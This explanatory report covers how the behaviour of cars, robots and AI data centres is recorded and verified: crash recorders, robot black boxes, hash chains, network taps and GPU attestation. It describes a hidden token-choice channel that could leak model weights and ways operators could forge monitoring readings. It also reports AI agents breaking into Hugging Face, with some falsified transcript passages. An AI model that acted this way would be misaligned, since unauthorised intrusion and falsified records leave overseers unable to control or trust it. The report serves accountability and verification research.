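They support their method mainly with examples that look sensible. In one, a recording of malware, they say distillation correctly picked out the second clock cycle, when the program set its mode of attack. But the weights in the 2021 paper are 0.215 for the second cycle and 0.779 for the fourth. If those numbers are right, the method ranked the fourth cycle above the second.

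*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a more demanding test for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of that learning should change. For example, if a model calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The researchers randomised whole networks at once, layer by layer until every layer was random, and one layer at a time with the others left intact.

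Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did badly in the 2018 tests because their highlights barely changed when the researchers randomised the layers nearest the network's output. A method can produce a convincing picture by tracing the outlines of objects, which an edge detector does very quickly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that maps resembling an edge detector's output can look coherent but have nothing to do with the model's decision.

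Integrated gradients did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). Randomising only the last layer of the Inception image classifier reduced the correlation between the original and new maps almost to zero.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task, so the test itself is open to dispute. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the right label, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. This makes the earlier verdict on that method less certain. But passing does not prove that an explanation is right because, according to the same paper, nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

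Changing the input gives a more direct check. Li and colleagues use a version called input ablation, which removes part of a text and measures how the model's output changes. If the customer's file has 40 lines, an analyst can remove each line in turn with 40 forward passes, which takes less than half the computation of integrated gradients. If the advice changes when she removes the line about an old debt, that line affected the advice. When two lines are each enough to produce the same advice, removing only one changes nothing, so this test can miss both. She could then remove each pair of lines in turn, which takes 780 passes, or about 51 seconds at the speed assumed above. Faster hardware does improve the explanation in this case, because it lets her test more possible reasons in the same time.

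## What have recorders in cars and robots shown?

Recorders in cars and robots take very few measurements, but these have shown investigators what a machine was doing just before an accident, and sometimes which part failed. Investigators still depend on whoever holds the data to cooperate, and in two well-known cases, involving Tesla and Cruise, they did not get all the data when they needed it.

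### What a crash recorder stores

An event data recorder is a device or function in a car that saves a short record of a crash. In the regulation 49 CFR Part 563, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets out what the recorder must store. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the recorder holds its readings in temporary memory, where new values continuously overwrite old ones. When a trigger occurs, it copies the readings to memory that survives a loss of power.

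The recorder saves a record when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires. That change in speed is an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, while emergency braking on a dry road reaches roughly 1 g, so braking alone does not trigger a recording. Some serious accidents also fail to trigger one. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h loses only about 1.4 km/h in the impact, so its recorder may store nothing.

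Every recorder must save 15 items. For the seconds before the crash, these include the car's speed, the accelerator's position and whether the driver was pressing the brake. During the impact, the recorder stores the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. It also records whether the driver wore a seat belt, whether the airbag warning light was on and when the front airbags fired. The regulation's definition of event data excludes audio and video.

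The 2023 text requires five seconds of data before the crash, sampled twice a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, in response to an act of Congress that required the agency to work out how long a record investigators need. The distances below are for a car travelling at 50 km/h.

| | 5 seconds at 2 Hz | 20 seconds at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
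| Samples per signal | 10 | 200 |
| Distance covered | 69 m | 278 m |
| Distance between samples | 6.9 m | 1.4 m |

The longer record should show whether a driver rolled through a stop sign before a collision at a junction. The faster sampling should capture events that fell between the old samples, such as a driver briefly pressing the wrong pedal.

Most new cars do not have to meet this requirement yet. The 2024 rule set a deadline of September 2027, but manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and larger capacitors, which power the recorder while it saves the data if the car's electrical system fails. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore phases the requirement in, applying it to 25 per cent of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. Cars not yet covered need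 only ten samples per signal.

The regulation also applies only to cars that have a recorder, and Part 563 does not require manufacturers to fit one. A rule like this gives manufacturers a reason to stop recording. Over 99 per cent of vehicles have recorders, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that opposed the delay. But the industry had warned that some manufacturers might switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA took this risk seriously, although it had estimated that the upgrade would cost only $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle.

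### Who was driving

A crash recorder cannot always show whether a person or a computer was in control. Its brake reading, for example, comes from a sensor for pressure on the pedal, so if software applies the brakes, the record may show the car slowing down with the brake "off".

UN Regulation 157 deals with this by requiring a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways but can ask the driver to take over. The DSSAD stores the time and type of certain events, such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a serious failure. It therefore records who was in control even if the car never crashes.

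Suppose a system issues a takeover request at 14:03:10 and the car hits a lorry at 14:03:12, before the driver touches the controls. The DSSAD's entries would show that the system was still driving. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* also describes using such entries to help investigators check whether the system followed the correct procedure. The entries would not show why the system failed to avoid the lorry.

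Regulators have had to negotiate the recorder's purpose. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by a co-chair of the UN group on both kinds of recorder, described a function that could establish the cause of any crash and the status of the driving system and the driver. The UN's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, later agreed on a narrower main purpose, to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. Courts may use the data to decide liability, but the requirements were not written mainly for them.

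In the United States, a group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for these recorders, calling the DSSAD a "Scientific Witness". NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule under discussion, but it is taking part in UN talks on a global regulation for automated driving that may require a DSSAD.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously log sensor readings and the machine's internal status. Winfield argued in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require such a device in all robots and some AI systems.

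A draft standard followed. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, define fields for three parts of a robot's activity:

- **Inputs:** readings from touch, infrared and motion sensors, camera images, sound and the user's commands.
- **Decisions:** a four-digit code for what the robot decided to do next, with an optional reason.
- **Outputs:** the position each motor was told to reach, the position it actually reached and any text reply.

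In one example, a wheeled robot logs code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" as it turns left to avoid something on its right. An investigator can compare that reason with the infrared readings in the same record, two of which are higher than the rest. By default, the robot would log movements and short-range sensor readings about every two seconds and camera images about every ten. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

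The decision field is optional, as are nearly all the others, so a robot could comply with the draft without recording any decisions. Each record carries a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but someone who deliberately changed a record could calculate a new checksum, so the log described in the draft is not tamper-evident.

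Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One proposed benefit is a robot that can answer when its user asks "Why did you just do that?", but it would have to read its own log to do so. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

The decision field is a harder problem because the robot's own software has to supply the reason. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a log of the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that reasons about ethics, would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible if the governor uses explicit rules, since the log can record which rule applied. But a neural network has no such list of rules, and its internal states are activations that an analyst would have to interpret with the methods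 described earlier. A reason the network generates for its decision may not be what caused it.

### Three staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project tested the idea by staging accidents and asking investigators who did not know the script to work out what had happened. The first accident, staged in 2022, involved a Pepper care robot that followed a pre-programmed behaviour. In the second, staged in 2023, a software virus had changed the behaviour of a child's robotic dog. The project reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role in the first and the cause of the misbehaviour in the second.

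The third has the most detailed account, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). A volunteer playing a warehouse worker, "Paul", wore a powered frame that helps with lifting. In the story, Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, drops a box on his face and is found unconscious. The recorder was designed to log 12 values once a second, including the position and torque of each elbow and signals from sensors on the arm muscles.

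Two investigators interviewed the witnesses and then examined the log. Every value had dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so they concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. This was correct, as the organisers had disconnected it. The log showed no arm movement by the frame during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his supervisor. But a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle signals, so the investigators had little confidence in this finding.

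The row of zeros could equally have meant that the recorder had failed. Winfield and colleagues call it "clear and unambiguous", but for this reason they also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal. Paul's testimony helped to settle which had happened, since he said that the frame had stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. The investigators found the log hard to understand and wanted software to plot or replay it. They thought that reading it before the interviews would have led to better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

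These trials are encouraging but limited. No second team investigated the same accident without the log, so the trials do not measure how much the log helped. The causes were a pre-programmed behaviour, a virus and a power cut, and no investigator had to explain a decision made by a learned model.

### When the company holds the record

In real accidents, unlike the staged ones, the company that made the machine may have reason to fear what the data will show. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025, the federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33 per cent responsible and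 ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The two sides had also fought over the car's data. The Washington Post reported that the car sent a detailed record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the record. The lawyers' expert later recovered data from the car's computer that showed the upload had happened, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. Tesla denied hiding the file and said it had believed the data was missing. Either way, the lawyers could not get the record until their expert had recovered data from the car.

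On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but still hit her, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Engineers who studied the car's intact logs for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of staying where it was. They could explain the car's decision because the software sorted collisions into named types and had a set response to each.

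Cruise had video of the dragging and showed it to officials, but connection problems interrupted the playback in some meetings. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, staff did not point out the dragging and relied on the video to show it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In a settlement with the US Department of Justice, it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

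Better sensors would not have solved either problem, because an outside party needs to know that a record exists and be able to get a complete copy without relying on the company to find or describe it. A crash recorder comes closer to meeting these needs than a company's server, because Part 563 requires manufacturers to make tools or methods for reading the recorder commercially available.

### Who may read the data

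Easier access for investigators also makes it easier for others to learn how someone drives. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a crash recorder the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Anyone else can access the data only under an exception, such as the owner's consent or a court order. NHTSA points to another exception for traffic safety research, if the researchers do not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle's identification number.

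The Act covers data that the recorder retains, but it does not clearly give the owner control over a separate copy on a manufacturer's server, the kind of record in dispute after the Key Largo crash. Ownership rights also do little for a victim who was not in the car. Benavides Leon's family had no ownership claim to the data and had to obtain it through the court.

The European Union puts more emphasis on what the recorder may reveal. Manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation, provide it through a standard interface and allow it to be anonymised. The EU's vehicle safety regulation bars the recorder from storing the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that could identify the owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis. These rules suit researchers comparing thousands of crashes, but an investigator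 in a dispute about one crash has to link the record to the car some other way, for example by removing the recorder from the wreck herself.

### Why a language model is harder to record

A crash recorder can work with a small memory because the car detects a crash by its jolt. The refused loan in the earlier example produces no such signal, since the chip processes a refusal like any other answer. By the time the customer complains six months later, a recorder that kept only the last 20 seconds would have overwritten everything about the decision. The recorder would therefore need a software trigger, such as the one for credit decisions described earlier.

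The amount of data is also far larger for a language model. Even under the new US rule, a car's recorder keeps a total of 600 speed, accelerator and brake readings from before a crash. The block outputs of the 13-billion-weight model described earlier total about 41 million numbers for a 200-token answer.

Engineers also defined what a brake reading meant before they built the car, and an investigator can look up that definition, but nobody did this for a model's activations. The parts of a robot's log that apply most easily to a language model are the user's command, the text reply and the software version. These would help the loan investigator only if she could get them from the bank and trust that they were complete.

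## Can a data centre keep records that its operator cannot alter?

A data centre can use well-established cryptography, with little overhead, to keep records that its operator cannot secretly change later. It is much harder to ensure that the records are true and complete when they are made. Several proposals try to do this by capturing data at the hardware, but nobody has yet built a complete system.

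### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number, the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

Each entry's hash in the log also covers the hash before it:

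h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)

H is the hash function, record i is the new entry and h(i − 1) is the previous hash. Suppose the bank in the loan example logs 1,000 decisions in a day, and record 400 is its refusal of the customer's loan. If someone at the bank later changes that record, h(400) changes, and so does every hash after it, up to h(1000).

After altering a record, the bank could recalculate all 601 hashes in a fraction of a second, so it also has to send the latest hash to someone else, such as a regulator, every evening. The regulator stores only 32 bytes a day. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the chain from the bank's records and compares the result with the regulator's copy. The bank could still rewrite the morning's entries before the evening, but sending a hash every minute would leave it little time. The robot recorder described earlier lacks the protection of a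 hash held by someone else.

Checking one record in a chain means recalculating every later hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. If the log holds a million records, the bank can prove that the customer's record is in it by revealing that record and about 20 hashes.

Neither structure shows whether an entry was true when the bank wrote it. The log will preserve a false entry if the bank records one model but runs a cheaper one, and the chain will remain intact if the bank never logs a decision. A recorder attached to the hardware could help with both problems because the operator would no longer choose what goes into the log.

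### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit proposed an early design of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on rules for large training runs. In the version that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes, the hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments during training, calculates a hash of each one and stores the hash securely. The developer keeps the full snapshots.

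In an audit, the developer hands over snapshots that match the stored hashes, along with the code and data needed to repeat the training between them. The auditor can then re-run randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether this produces roughly the same weights.

The timing of snapshots has to be unpredictable so that the developer cannot pause forbidden work whenever one is due. If a chip spends 10 per cent of its time on forbidden work, each snapshot has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. Thirty snapshots would have a chance of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, of catching it at least once.

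The snapshots need a manageable amount of storage. To restart training from one, an auditor needs both the weights and the optimiser's records. Together these take about 140 gigabytes for the 13-billion-weight model described earlier. Hourly snapshots over 90 days would fill about 300 terabytes, or fifteen 20-terabyte drives, while their hashes would take less than 70 kilobytes.

The audit itself is more difficult. Skilled engineers might need a lot of time to check that a developer had not subtly disguised forbidden work, and they would see the developer's code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a developer might be able to fake the results of training that never took place, so auditors would need further tests to detect this.

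Snapshots would also help identify the model behind an inference service, since the model's weights must be in memory. They could reveal that the bank's supplier had switched to a cheaper model, but a random snapshot would probably miss the moment the chip processed the customer's file.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

To record individual requests, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. They would put a gateway device on every connection to the outside world. For outgoing data, it works as follows:

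1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header where the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers. It uses random numbers that combine one secret choice from the operator with one from the verifier, so neither can control the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them cannot carry a message either.
3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fibre.
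4. A splitter on the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, which the operator uses to check that only hashes leave the building.
5. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the operator must then send the matching data to a separate secure facility for checking.

If answers have no other route out of the data centre, the operator cannot omit one from this log or replace it with a different one. But the tap records only the text, so a false claim about which model wrote it would go unnoticed until someone repeated the computation.

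The size of each group is a compromise. One hash per packet would produce an enormous number of hashes, but with one hash per month, the verifier would have to repeat a month's work to check it.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Their estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the service sends every token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. The operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put this at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, though the figure covers only the drives. Storing each token as a 4-byte number and reconstructing the formatting later would take about 25 petabytes a year.

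### Checking a random sample

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds a way to check the recorded data. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The system it describes is meant for agreements between rival countries and assumes that guards and inspectors control access to the data centre.

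The taps again send out only hashes. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest, which states what each range of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier can demand a check at any later time:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random.
2. The operator supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate computers in a sealed part of the data centre receive this material. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
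4. Each computer compares the data with the hashes, repeats the computation and checks whether the work obeyed the agreed rules, for example by using only approved models.
5. If the computers reach the same verdict, the verifier receives a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

An operator that cannot produce matching data fails immediately. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or there may be a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the three computers disagree, no result leaves the room, and the parties investigate that too.

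A computer simple enough to be secure would be too slow to run a large model, so each party can pass the heavy computation to an ordinary accelerator without giving it the answer that the operator claimed. Even a compromised accelerator could then match the claimed answer only by doing the computation correctly.

The verifier does not need to repeat everything. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

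P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With 1 per cent of records false and 300 re-runs, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Cankaya gives these results for other cases:

| Records re-run | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are as informative for a billion records as for a million. Sampling therefore takes relatively little computation for very large services. However, the operator must not be able to predict the sample, and the formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If re-runs exposed only half of the false records, the chance of detection with 300 re-runs would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

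Sampling works well against an operator that often falsifies records, but it is a poor way to find a single false one. If the bank falsified only the customer's record out of a million, 300 random checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Her investigator should instead ask for that record, which the manifest would help to locate.

Cankaya's alternative to the sealed room is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. These proofs are slow to generate. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a language model with 13 billion weights, while the pass itself takes well under a second.

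Even so, sampling could make them practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. This would cover only one in 1.6 million requests to a service running on 200,000 GPUs. But if every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules.

### Why repeated computations can differ

Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same numbers, because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

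Different chips can add the same numbers in different orders, and so can a single chip when the number of requests it processes together changes. The results can then differ slightly, though usually too little to affect the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

If a verifier accepts small deviations, a dishonest operator could hide a message in the answers by choosing between the acceptable tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing checks leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At full load, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer, but they consider this hidden channel by far the largest remaining gap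 in their design.

The alternative is to record enough detail to reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while a service is running, and logging it takes one number per pass. If the software picks tokens at random, the log also needs the starting value of the random number generator.

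With this information, software can imitate the original chip's order of additions, so the verifier does not need identical hardware. Cankaya reports doing this for a small language model, Qwen3 4B, using a prototype not yet optimised for speed. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published programs that make one of its large models give identical results whatever the batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed.

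Exact reproduction would also prevent false alarms. If 0.1 per cent of accurate records failed when re-run, a sample of 300 would contain at least one failure about 26 per cent of the time. Cankaya notes that a mismatch alone is not enough to tell whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Rival countries would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as a violation, but routinely excusing mismatches as faults would make it less risky for an operator to cheat.

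### An observer beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a small processor to each accelerator to monitor work missed by taps at the edge of a data centre. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the accelerator.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers giving this processor access to the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the processor. It could do this by replacing the accelerator's network card, which already handles much of this traffic. The processor could check a rule on the spot, such as a limit on the amount of training, and sign a certificate that reveals only the result. It could also stop an accelerator that broke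 the rule, which a recorder alone cannot do.

The processor could keep hashes of memory snapshots, as in Shavit's proposal, or a detailed log that stays in the enclosure unless there is an incident. Regulators could also receive the log after a delay, when the developer's secrets are less valuable.

The proposal estimates that a log of every kernel would grow by 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, assuming ten kernels a second and 1 kilobyte for each. Ten kernels a second seems far too low for inference. If a model with 40 blocks runs at least one kernel per block and generates a token every 5 milliseconds, it launches at least 8,000 kernels a second, so the log would grow by at least 8 megabytes a second. The sequence of kernels repeats for every token, so compression should shrink the log considerably.

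Kernel names alone would not prove that the accelerator did the arithmetic correctly, so the added processor could recompute randomly chosen parts of the work. The proposal suggests giving this processor about 1/192 of the computing power of a GPU from Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after Hopper. It could then repeat about half a per cent of the work, which should be plenty to detect regular cheating.

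Any version built into new chips would be slow to deploy. The proposal's estimate is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts the design to when the new chips replace older ones in the most advanced AI work. Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be quicker, but an attacker might find that device easier to disconnect.

### What exists so far

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could, if fully developed, check compliance largely on its own:

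- **On the chip:** security features that make the chip sign records of its own work, which depend on attestation.
- **Outside the chip:** network taps, and sensors for physical signals such as power draw.
- **Through people:** programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

The four designs above belong mainly to the first three layers:

| Design | What it records | Layer | Stage of development |
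|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*) | Hashes of memory at random moments | Chip features, or re-computation combined with sensors | Proposal |
| Gateway (Cankaya and colleagues) | Hashes of all traffic in and out | Network taps | Simulation in software |
| Random checks (Cankaya) | Hashes of traffic, plus the operator's manifest | Network taps | Working draft, with a prototype for repeating computations |
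| FlexHEG (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*) | Snapshots or logs from an added processor | Network taps, or chip features if built in | Early prototype that measures power |

Some of the components are already in commercial use. Cankaya reports that the German stock exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. University researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, the speed of a typical connection at the edge of a data centre. The simulated gateway reached about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower, but it ran as ordinary Python code without dedicated hardware.

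The parts have not been tested together, especially against an operator with the resources of a government. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which seems modest for finding out whether the combination works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that, for now, determined operators could probably get around the technical layers. The layers that rely on people could be ready sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

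### Chips that nobody declared

All these designs monitor only hardware that the verifier knows about. A country could honestly record everything in its declared data centres while training a forbidden model somewhere else. Cankaya and colleagues do not address this problem.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracking chips from factory to destruction and regularly checking the location and owner of a random sample. It cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 40,000 of these, or 1 per cent, had gone to a secret site, checking 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. This would require a complete register of the chips and a way to stop owners from presenting substitutes. Chips sold before the register began might never appear in it.

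Another option is to make chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, so that a hidden data centre would soon become useless. But this gives whoever issues the licences power over the chips, and the chips would have to resist tampering by owners who can take them apart. Satellite images and whistleblowers could also help find large sites. The scheme covers operations using thousands of chips for several months and might exempt small users, such as the bank.

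Declared chips can also do undeclared work. A gateway at the boundary does not stop this work, but it makes the results harder to send out. One check is to compare the declared work with how much the chips could have done in that time, since chips fully occupied by declared work have no capacity left for a hidden job.

Cankaya also describes a test for hidden data. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random numbers, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of them under a tight deadline. If a hidden model took up part of the memory, some of the numbers would be missing. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives, and it would interrupt normal service. Experiments are at an early stage.

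### What a record needs to explain behaviour

A hash can show that someone changed a record, but if the bank deletes the customer's file, nobody can recover it from the hash. The operator therefore has to keep the original data for as long as anyone might ask for an explanation.

The details needed to repeat a computation also help explain it, because an investigator can use them to rerun the model and test what influenced the refusal. If the original hashes match, she has good evidence that she is studying the right computation.

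AI agents carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers, and an agent's action may depend on a file it read an hour earlier or a message from another agent. The record therefore has to include these as well as the prompt and answer.

Records other than hardware measurements can be useful in practice. In July 2026, agents run by the AI developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on two collections of non-hardware records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and the other about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning text of a single agent.

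These records lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of messages. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, although those it found were small. A hash chain would not have exposed these passages, because they were already false when they were recorded. A recorder that the agents could not tamper with could have provided a second record for comparison, at least for commands that passed through it.

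The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data. They worked at its offices for six days in total, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Lodged hashes would have let them check that nobody had altered the transcripts after the hashes were lodged, and hashes from a network tap might have revealed missing traffic.

The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The reasoning text also needs testing, like the reasons in a robot's log, and an investigator would need the model's weights and the ability to run it again to do this.

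According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants to know what "motives" drove the agents and how these arose from their training and the conditions they worked in. Investigators cannot learn how training contributed from transcripts alone. They would also need the training data and earlier versions of the weights, which developers would already have to keep under Shavit's proposal. Investigators could then run each version in the same situation to find out when the behaviour first appeared.

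## How can a verifier trust what a chip reports?

A verifier can trust a chip's report if the chip signs it with a secret key that the operator cannot extract, and if the verifier knows which software produced it. Recent data-centre GPUs can sign statements about their identity and software this way, but not yet their readings of power and activity. The protection is weaker against an operator who keeps the chip in its own building for years, so researchers have looked for tests that do not depend on trusting the chip.

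### How an operator can forge a reading

A GPU's readings pass through software that the operator controls. To hide a training run that draws 700 watts, the operator could change the monitoring program to report 300. Monfared and colleagues note that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no sealed logging, a built-in record that the operator cannot alter.

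This is less of a problem for a cloud provider that monitors its customers. A customer who rents GPU time controls only their own programs, so the provider can read the GPU from the host and believe the result. A regulator who monitors the provider has no such advantage. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari write that a regulator could rely on their classifier only with three protections:

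1. The monitoring program must read the values through a path that the operator cannot tamper with, such as firmware that the GPU checks when it starts. Otherwise the operator can return invented values.
2. A key held in the hardware must sign the readings, together with a fresh random number. The signature stops the operator from swapping in another job's readings on the way to the verifier. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old recording of permitted work.
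3. The hardware must verify the monitoring software, including what the classifier has learned. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

None of these would correct a sensor that someone has physically bypassed, as overclockers do with the resistors that measure a graphics card's current. The GPU would then put a valid signature on a false reading.

### How attestation works

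Attestation already provides something like the second and third protections, but for software rather than sensor readings. It relies on digital signatures. The chip signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the message.

On an NVIDIA GPU, the process has five steps:

1. **Identity.** NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique secret key, fused into the chip, and issues a certificate for it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
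2. **Measured start-up.** The GPU calculates hashes of its firmware and combines some of them with the fused secret to produce the key that will sign its reports. Altered firmware should therefore lead to a different key.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number, known as a nonce.
4. **Reply.** The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and the hashes. The report travels through the operator's driver, but any change to it would make the signature invalid.
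5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with the published ones.

NVIDIA publishes the expected hashes for each version of its drivers and firmware in signed files, which its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier's results include the driver version, whether the nonce matches and whether the measurements agree with the reference values.

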